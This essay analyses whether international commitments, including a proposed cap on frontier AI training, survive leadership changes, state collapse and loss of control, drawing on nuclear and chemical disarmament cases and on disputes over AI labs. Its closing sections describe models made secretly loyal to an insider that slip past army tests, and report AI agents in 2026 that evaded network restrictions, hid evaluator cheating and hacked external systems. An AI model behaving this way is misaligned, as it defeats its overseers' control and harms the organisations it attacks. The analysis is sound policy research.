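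A change of leader threatens a country's promises more when the new leader depends on different supporters. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced a dataset that records a change only when the new leader's main support comes from different groups in society than the previous leader's did. If one general replaces another with the backing of the same army, the country has a new leader but probably much the same foreign policy. A revolution that brings in the army's enemies puts the country's promises at far greater risk.

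The alliance study suggests that a change of leader is least harmful where institutions outlast the leader, but it shows only an association. Revolutions and coups often happen during wars and economic crises, which might end alliances on their own. Democracies may also be more careful about which alliances they join. Even in a democracy, a training cap may be harder to keep than an alliance after a change of power, because an alliance protects both members while a cap stops them from doing something they might badly want to do.

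### Punishing leaders instead of states

An international agreement legally binds the state, whoever governs it, but other states can aim their response at the person in office. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) models a strategy in which foreign states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated until he leaves office, then resume cooperation with his successor.

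Citizens have a reason to remove a leader who has been caught cheating, since his departure restores the benefits of cooperation. They will do so if those benefits outweigh the burden of removing him. Regular elections make removal fairly easy, so an elected leader who wants to stay in office should be more careful to keep his promises. A dictator with a loyal army has less to fear, so foreign states have less reason to trust him.

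The strategy is also fairer than punishing a whole country for decades because of one ruler. But it works poorly when control is weak. If voters remove a president because a laboratory ignored her orders, the next president inherits the same laboratory. If the laboratory's owner secretly directs the government, he can let the president lose office and find another. Foreign states would have to punish whoever made the decision, and they may not know who that is.

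McGillivray and Smith's model includes "noise", meaning that other states observe compliance imperfectly. This is a serious problem for a training cap, because a leader could lose office over a prohibited run that never happened or stay in office because nobody detected a real one.

### Two American withdrawals

A party with strong control over its own side can still abandon a promise. The United States has some of the world's most capable government agencies, yet it has left two major agreements after electing a new president.

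In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments, not a treaty, and did not seek the Senate's consent. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran started to exceed them the following year.

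The Paris climate agreement, by contrast, is a binding treaty. President Obama joined it in 2016, again without a vote in the Senate. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, President Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. Neither exit breached the agreement, which allows a party to leave a year after giving notice.

The American government could have kept both promises, so this was not involuntary defection in the ordinary sense. Its firm control made the reversal on Iran more effective, because banks and companies around the world obeyed the restored sanctions much as they had responded to the earlier relief. If a weaker government had announced its withdrawal, trade with Iran might have continued.

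Putnam's broad idea of ratification still helps to explain what happened. Obama made both agreements without the Senate because he was very unlikely to win the two-thirds majority a treaty needs there. This got the agreements started but did not win over their opponents, who were able to reject the agreements later by winning an election.

The two withdrawals do not overturn what Leeds and colleagues found about democracies, because their study covered eight decades of alliances and the agreements the United States left were of a different kind. The Senate had approved America's main alliances by large majorities, and both parties supported them for most of that period. The institutions that made those alliances durable hardly applied to the Iran deal.

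Starting afresh with each new leader also has limits. Other states welcomed the United States back to the Paris agreement in 2021, as McGillivray and Smith's strategy would suggest. But in the talks on reviving the nuclear deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave it again. Biden could not give one, the talks failed, and Trump returned to office in 2025.

Senate approval would not have been a complete guarantee either. In 1972 the Senate approved the treaty limiting missile defences, but President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

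## What happened to arms-control promises when states collapsed or split?

States that collapsed or split have mostly given up the weapons they admitted to having. Promises about how governments would behave afterwards have been kept less often, and the most famous breach was by Russia, which had firm control of its own forces. The main cases are the Soviet Union after 1991, Syria from 2013 and Libya in 2016.

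| | Soviet successor states | Syria | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine | Bashar al-Assad's government, during a civil war | Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2004. The interim government in Tripoli handled the 2016 removal |
| Who held the weapons | Crews in all four countries, with launch authority in Moscow | The Syrian armed forces | By 2016, forces that backed Tripoli |
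| What inspectors checked | Missiles, bombers and silos | Declared chemicals, factories and munitions | Declared chemicals and munitions |
| What left | All nuclear warheads outside Russia, by November 1996 | Nearly 1,200 tonnes of chemicals, by June 2014 | About 500 tonnes of chemicals, in August 2016 |
| What failed | Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders | The declaration and the ban on use | Gaddafi's declaration |

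### One treaty, four heirs

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before the treaty took effect. The rule that a state continues to exist when its government changes was little help, because the state itself had broken up and its long-range nuclear weapons were in four of the countries that emerged.

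According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, Ukraine had an estimated 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, and 2,275 tactical warheads, for shorter ranges, in 1991. By the same estimates, Kazakhstan had 1,410 strategic warheads and an uncertain number of tactical ones, and Belarus had 100 strategic and 725 tactical warheads. Ukraine's strategic arsenal was larger than those of Britain, France and China combined.

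Negotiators first considered making only Russia and the United States parties to START and treating Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as "basing countries". According to the American government's commentary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, one reason was that making the three full parties might imply that they owned and controlled the weapons on their territory. That would have conflicted with their joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. But the three thought leaving them out would slight their independence.

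The United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine reached an agreement in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. The *Protocol to the Treaty*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, made the last four jointly responsible for the Soviet Union's obligations. All but Russia also promised to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine had refused to accept a date because it could not say when its parliament would act. The four countries shared a single set of limits and inspections. For example, the United States could make ten visits a year in total to count the warheads on missiles, and it could choose which of the four countries to visit.

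The three smaller states would not accept a protocol that treated them differently from Russia, so their leaders instead sent separate letters to President George H. W. Bush, each promising to eliminate the weapons within seven years of START's entry into force. Belarus had worded its letter more loosely than the others, so its delegation confirmed in Lisbon that the letter was binding. Secretary of State James Baker then announced that he was signing the protocol on the basis that all three letters were binding.

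### Who could launch the weapons

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined a treaty covering nuclear weapons that they could not fire, because the launch codes were in Moscow. In an agreement of 30 December 1991, Russia had accepted that its president would seek the agreement of the other three leaders before using the weapons. According to the American commentary on the protocol by which the three states joined the treaty, this did not give them "control" of the weapons. This interpretation was convenient for those who wanted them to join the NPT.

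Ukraine claimed somewhat more. In his letter to Bush, President Leonid Kravchuk emphasised Ukraine's "right to control over the non-use" of the weapons on its soil. Ukraine also asked officers at the bases to swear loyalty to it. Specialists have disagreed ever since about whether Ukraine could have taken over the launch systems. It had factories that built missiles and engineers who understood them, but depended on Russia to service the warheads.

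Effective control of the missiles was divided. Moscow could launch them, while Ukraine could guard them, obstruct their removal or hand them over. Ukraine only needed to be able to hand them over to keep its promise.

### How the warheads left

The tactical warheads were back in Russia by May 1992. The strategic ones took longer, mainly because of Ukraine. *Three Years in the Making* (2024), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, recounts that START could not take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the NPT. Belarus joined in July 1993, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1995). But in November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START on conditions that would have required the country to eliminate only 42 percent of the warheads on its territory.

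Ukraine, Russia and the United States ended the deadlock in January 1994 by agreeing to an exchange in instalments. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. If either side stopped, the other would lose at most one instalment, so neither had to rely heavily on what the other might do years later.

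American money paid for much of the work. In late 1991 Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that initially let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme bought containers and safer railway wagons for warheads, and paid contractors to cut up bombers and blow up silos. In the January deal the United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million. It also helped found a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, since they might otherwise have sold their skills abroad.

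Chayes and Chayes thought many governments needed this kind of practical help. It also gave Ukraine a reason to continue, since stopping would mean losing the money. It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because Ukraine also wanted Western recognition and faced the prospect of ageing warheads it could not maintain.

Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, and START entered into force the same day. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001, about five weeks before START's seven-year deadline.

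Verification had one large gap. START limited missiles and required the destruction of silos, but it did not require anyone to destroy the warheads. In his letter, Kravchuk asked for international control to prevent anyone from reusing the warheads' nuclear components, but this was only a request. The United States could much more easily confirm that Ukraine no longer had nuclear weapons than confirm what Russia had done with them.

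### The Budapest Memorandum

On the day Ukraine joined the NPT, it signed a memorandum in Budapest with Russia, Britain and the United States. The text, printed as the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six points. The three nuclear powers reaffirmed that they would:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
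- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion
- ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if it became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against it, except if it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear state

In the sixth point, all four signatories agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments. None of the six points obliges anyone to defend Ukraine or specifies what happens if a signatory breaks a commitment. Belarus and Kazakhstan received almost identical memoranda.

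The English title of the Budapest Memorandum refers to "assurances", a word American officials preferred because "guarantees" suggested the kind of military protection that NATO members have. The Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that normally mean "guarantees", and all three texts are equally valid. No version contains a promise of military help, so the difference in wording matters less than it seems.

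Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum in 2014, Russia did not take part. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had no binding agreements. This argument fails under the rule of state continuity, because Ukraine had changed only its government. Russian officials also argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. This is wrong, because the memorandum's second point covers all force.

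Lawyers disagree about whether the Budapest Memorandum is a treaty. It took effect on signature, but Ukraine didn't register it with the United Nations until October 2014, almost twenty years later. In 2013, the American embassy in Belarus had described Belarus's version as not legally binding. Whether the memorandum is a treaty makes little difference to Russia's guilt, because the UN Charter already prohibited the use of force against Ukraine.

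#### What the breach shows

Many Ukrainians concluded that their country should have kept its nuclear weapons. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them because only a nuclear deterrent would reliably keep Russia out. President Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to give them up.

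The other view is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up. To get one, it would have needed new launch systems and its own means of maintaining warheads while its economy was collapsing. Western governments would probably have cut off aid, and Russia might have attacked before the work was finished. On this view, Ukraine exchanged an expensive and dangerous option for fuel, money and acceptance as an independent state.

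The second view is stronger as a judgement of what Ukraine could have done in 1994, but the exchange was still unsafe for Ukraine. Its bargaining power came from the warheads, which were gone by late 1996, while Russia had to keep its promises indefinitely. This is Fearon's commitment problem, because power shifted towards the side that had promised restraint.

The breach is weak evidence about unstable governments, however, because the state that broke its promise could have kept it, and the governments with little control over the weapons did hand them over.

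### Syria: a signature in the middle of a war

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Damascus suburbs in the Ghouta area. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death tolls ranging from 1,144 to 1,466. The United States threatened airstrikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and the convention entered into force for it a month later.

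The United States had recognised an opposition coalition as the legitimate representative of the Syrian people in December 2012. It still accepted Assad's signature because his forces had the weapons and the opposition could not hand them over.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid threatened strikes, according to an AFP report on Space War. It might therefore have been able to argue, under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, that the threat made its consent void. Neither Assad nor his successors appear to have made that argument.

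#### What left in 2014

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Roughly a tenth of this was an alcohol used to make sarin, which Syria destroyed on its own territory. Ships collected the rest from the port of Latakia, and the last load left on 23 June 2014, more than four months after the deadline. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the remainder. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

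By the end of October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had disclosed by then, a considerable achievement in a country at war. Fighting kept them from the other two.

#### What Syria kept

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. Inspectors had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The OPCW also had information about more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that might have been involved in the programme.

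Assad's forces also continued to use chemical weapons. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government later that year. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The government must have hidden some of its sarin or the means of making it in 2013, or acquired more afterwards. Chlorine posed a different problem because it has many lawful uses, and a government can keep it legally until turning it into a weapon.

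In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the organisation's members suspended several of Syria's rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

#### After Assad

Rebel forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW held that Syria's obligations remained valid "regardless of any change in government", and the new authorities accepted them. Inspectors visited a dozen sites in March and April 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

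The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's representative at the OPCW told Reuters that the finds included raw ingredients for sarin, according to *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects Russia mocks renewed investigation* (2026).

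In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). At the same meeting, the American representative described the bombs then awaiting destruction as empty, so destroying them removed delivery equipment but no chemical agent.

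On 23 November Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced that his country had also destroyed a first chemical "missile" under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). The "missile" was probably one of the rockets. Inspectors were still making discoveries that month. The OPCW's director-general said a team had found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

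Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes the findings against his government and accuses the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has a motive to make its predecessor look guilty, but inspectors saw the munitions themselves, and Russia joined the consensus that restored Syria's rights in July 2026. Russia's objection is more reasonable when it concerns who ordered a particular attack, because finding old munitions in storage cannot prove that.

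The restoration of Syria's rights was lenient. The 2021 decision required Syria to declare everything and settle all outstanding issues first, and by late May 2026 it had completed neither. But in November 2025 members had changed the procedure so that the OPCW's Executive Council could decide in light of "any progress made". This resembles McGillivray and Smith's strategy of starting afresh with a new leader.

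Assad had enough control to comply more fully but chose not to. His successors appear willing to comply but have had trouble doing so. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the inspectors, and the army opened an investigation. The OPCW has listed equipment, expertise and training that Syria lacks. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of security threats, and Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely.

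Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reported that at the end of November Syria asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and the destruction of its chemical weapons. More than thirteen years after Syria promised to give them up, nobody could yet say how many it had kept.

### Libya: removal under rival authorities

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, after Gaddafi agreed to give up his secret weapons programmes. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and a much larger stock of precursor chemicals. It had destroyed about half the mustard agent when the uprising of 2011 interrupted the work. The forces that overthrew Gaddafi then found undeclared shells filled with mustard agent, and the new authorities reported them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Libya finished destroying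 its mustard agent in January 2014, with foreign help.

Several hundred tonnes of chemical weapons precursors remained in Libya. By 2016 the interim government in Tripoli was competing for power with the House of Representatives and General Haftar in the east, and Islamic State held the coastal city of Sirte. Libya told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that it could not safely destroy the chemicals at home and asked for help.

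The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so other states needed special authority to take Libya's. The UN Security Council granted that authority in July 2016, as it had for Syria in 2013. Libyan forces had already brought the chemicals to the port of Misrata, whose militias backed the Tripoli government. A Danish ship took about 500 tonnes away at the end of August, and a German facility finished destroying them in late 2017.

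The shipment went ahead even though the eastern House voted against the Tripoli government that same month. The government needed to control only a storage site, a road and a port, rather than the whole country, for long enough to load a ship. Haftar also had no obvious interest in keeping chemicals that his enemies might obtain.

Material that stayed in Libya was harder to protect. In March 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing from a site outside the government's control. Haftar's forces said the next day that they had found the drums nearby.

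### Did removal work better than promises of future conduct?

In all three cases, Russia or other foreign governments removed the stocks that the departing or divided state had declared. The two most important promises about future conduct failed when Russia attacked Ukraine and Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Removal has done better because it needs a government to cooperate for months, while a promise of restraint needs several successive governments to cooperate for decades. If a state has a 5 percent chance each year of changing its mind or losing control, a one-year removal has a 95 percent chance of success, but a twenty-year promise has about a 36 percent chance.

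For more than thirty years, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine have kept their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, but weapons removed from a country can be returned. In 2023, Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons back into Belarus, 27 years after the last warheads had left. Russia says it keeps control of these weapons, and both governments maintain that the arrangement therefore complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

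The 2014 removal of Syria's chemical weapons covered everything the government had declared, but the declaration left out some of the weapons that mattered most. In both Syria and Libya, the hidden weapons came to light only after opponents of the old ruler took power. A successor who wants to discredit the previous government has good reason to open its files, so a violent change of government can sometimes help a treaty, though negotiators can't sensibly plan on it.

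Three cases, the Soviet, Syrian and Libyan ones, are too few to establish a general rule. They are well known partly because they were dramatic and the weapons were visibly removed. Great powers badly wanted these weapons gone and paid much of the cost, and in the Soviet case Russia already controlled the use of the warheads it received. The Libyan operation copied methods from the Syrian one, so the cases are not independent.

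Libya's conventional arsenals, by contrast, were looted in 2011, and weapons reached Mali and other nearby countries. American officials estimated that Gaddafi had acquired about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. By early 2012 an international effort had accounted for only about 5,000, although bombing had destroyed many others. The missiles were small and many groups wanted them, so no single owner could hand them over.

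### Why model files are different

Ukraine no longer had its warheads once they were in Russia, but anyone who hands over a model's files can keep a copy. Even the largest models fit on a few storage drives that one person could carry. If an unstable government surrendered its laboratory's model files to an international body, the other parties would learn that it had owned a copy, but not whether it had kept one.

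Undeclared copies of an AI model would also be harder to find than undeclared weapons. Syria's chemical weapons programme left munitions, factories, former staff whom inspectors could interview, and buried barrels that still contained traces of chemical agent years later. An AI laboratory would leave staff and documents too, but a file can be copied and kept without a factory or special storage.

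The specialised chips that companies use to train frontier models are a better match for the three cases because they are physical and countable. A large training run needs many thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Foreign governments could remove or disable the chips before the host government lost control of them, much as they shipped chemicals out of Misrata. This would make it harder to train a new model but would do much less to prevent the use of an existing one, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

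## How can control over frontier AI training fail?

Control over frontier AI training can become unstable, or someone other than the apparent signatory can capture it. When control is unstable, nobody can be sure of directing the training for long, so nobody's promise about it is reliable. When control has been captured, the captor directs the training firmly and could keep a promise about it, but the signatory could keep one only with the captor's permission.

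Suppose two people each claim to be chief executive of the laboratory in the training-cap example, and half the engineers obey each of them. A foreign government would gain little from either one's signature. Now suppose instead that a security chief has placed his own people over the engineers, and the lawful chief executive signs whatever he approves. The foreign government should then find out what the security chief wants, because he can order the engineers to observe the cap, though he may be no more honest than anyone else.

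| Route | Does the legal entity survive? | Who directs training afterwards? | Which promises fail? | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New board or owner | Usually, though its staff may leave | The new leadership, if the staff obey | Mainly voluntary pledges | They would notice the change, but perhaps not the new orders |
| State compulsion | Yes | The company's staff, on the state's orders | Limits on how anyone may use the models | Only if someone makes the orders public |
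| Theft of model files | Yes | The company, but the thief controls a copy | Promises to restrict or shut down that model | Perhaps not for a long time |
| Models secretly loyal to an insider | Yes | The insider | Any promise the insider wants to break | Probably not |
| AI systems exceeding their authorisation | Yes | The company, apart from the systems involved | Promises that systems will stay within limits | Possibly through the victims |
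| A leader who seizes a national programme | Yes, the state continues | That leader | Any promise the leader wants to break | Perhaps only after the seizure |
| A government its laboratories or local officials ignore | Yes, the state continues | The laboratories | Promises about what happens on its territory | Only if inspectors can get in |

### A new board or owner

Control of OpenAI was unstable for five days in November 2023. On 17 November the board of its non-profit parent used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board then appointed two successive interim chief executives within three days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

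The company survived and its contracts remained in force. But a promise about training from either interim chief executive would have been very unreliable, because the staff who would have carried it out were preparing to leave. The board had the authority to choose the chief executive but could not make the staff work for that person.

If the employees had left, OpenAI would still have had its obligations but almost nobody to perform them. Something like this happened to a smaller developer, Inflection AI, in March 2024. Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection survived as a company and signed the Seoul commitments two months later, although most of the people who had built its models had left. Microsoft signed them too, so the staff it had hired still worked for a signatory.

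After a merger, the combined company normally takes over both companies' contracts but has no general duty to keep their voluntary pledges. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the person in charge stayed the same because Elon Musk ran both companies. A sale to an unrelated buyer would put xAI's pledges at greater risk. Anthropic also gained new owners when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Shareholders may press for faster releases, but buying a share does not give anyone power over a training run.

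### When a government gives the orders

A government can try to decide what a developer's models do without replacing the developer's board or owners. The American government tried this with Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon originally accepted these limits, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). But in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

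Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said the Pentagon had also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

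#### What the law might compel

Rozenshtein distinguished between demanding Claude without the contractual limits and demanding that Anthropic retrain it. For the first demand, the government could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sold Claude without limits to nobody, so this would be a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording arguably favoured the government.

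Forced retraining would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a court might treat a company's choices about training as protected speech. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock iPhones, one judge refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger statute for forced retraining than it had in that case.

Forced retraining would be a clear case of capture. Anthropic would survive and its managers would keep their jobs, but its engineers would train the model the Pentagon wanted. If the company had promised a foreign government that its models would never guide autonomous weapons, it might be unable to keep that promise. Other states would, however, have a stronger legal claim against the United States, because Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treats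 a company's conduct as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions. If the US government ordered a training run above a treaty cap, it could not avoid responsibility by blaming the company.

#### What the government did instead

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). His announcement barred Pentagon contractors from all business with Anthropic, but the formal designation was narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the designation affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

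The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because it exceeded the statute and punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official said a week after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. This was correct because the other designation remained in force.

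On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation 2–1. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority gave weight to Claude's refusal to help one agency's researchers and to Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

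The case was still open in late November. The government had asked the full court not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

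The government took business away from Anthropic but did not take over its training, and the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning depended on the company's continuing control of how Claude was trained. The ruling may still weaken that control. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that depends on government contracts might drop its restrictions before the government asks it to.

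Outsiders could follow this dispute because journalists reported it and both sides made public statements. Rozenshtein wrote that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If a developer quietly accepts an order to change a classified model, foreign governments may have no way to find out.

### Stolen model files

When someone steals a model, the laboratory's managers can no longer limit what other people do with it, though they still control the staff and the next training run. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the files of its LLaMA model, someone posted them publicly online. Meta could not take the model back, but it went on to train many more.

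If someone steals a model's files, the laboratory can still keep a promise about the size of its training runs, but it cannot keep a promise to exclude certain users from the stolen copy or to shut that copy down. A thief with enough chips could train the copy further, though the files would not give him the people or machines to build the next model from scratch. If he passed copies to others, no one would have stable control of the model, even if the laboratory still firmly controlled everything else.

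The owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft for some time, since it still has the original. For about a year from May 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. Google did not discover this until December 2023. The files described hardware, and a laboratory may guard its best models more closely, so the case is only a rough guide to how long a stolen model would go unnoticed.

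### Models loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the British research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an unlawful order. AI systems that could replace these people might not refuse.

Forethought identifies three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI workers that openly obey them above everyone else. A few people might have exclusive access to models that are better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Or someone might build models that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to that person.

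These dangers could reinforce each other. A chief executive might first replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He could then tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor. The army might then buy robots that run on those models. The army's tests might miss the hidden loyalty, particularly if the developer's models were much more capable than the ones the testers used. The executive could then use the robots to stage a coup.

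This is a conditional forecast. According to Forethought, all three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two involving loyalty also require institutions such as armies and governments to deploy it. By then, researchers had trained models to deceive users about their aims, but Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed would have been very difficult at the time. Models have improved considerably since, but that does not show that anyone can now do this undetected.

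The argument is strongest where it concerns the power of executives. They can ask for unrestricted access by saying it makes them more productive, and employees may find it hard to refuse. Forethought also pointed out that developers did not have to tell the public how capable their internal models were. California has since required the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This helps, but an executive who controlled the assessors could mislead the state too.

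The whole sequence is less certain, because the plan could fail at any stage. A researcher might talk before losing her job, or a later test might expose the loyalty. Rival developers with equally good models could help the army check what it was buying. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve and that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but still considers the risk serious with several.

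If an insider did succeed, foreign inspectors might find nothing wrong, because the board would be in place, the records would be in order, and the model would pass its tests. This would be capture, but the promises of the company or army using the model would seem reliable until the insider wanted to break them.

### Systems that exceed their authorisation

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of incidents at OpenAI between May and July. During internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried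 to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined it.

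OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. It later found a fourth.

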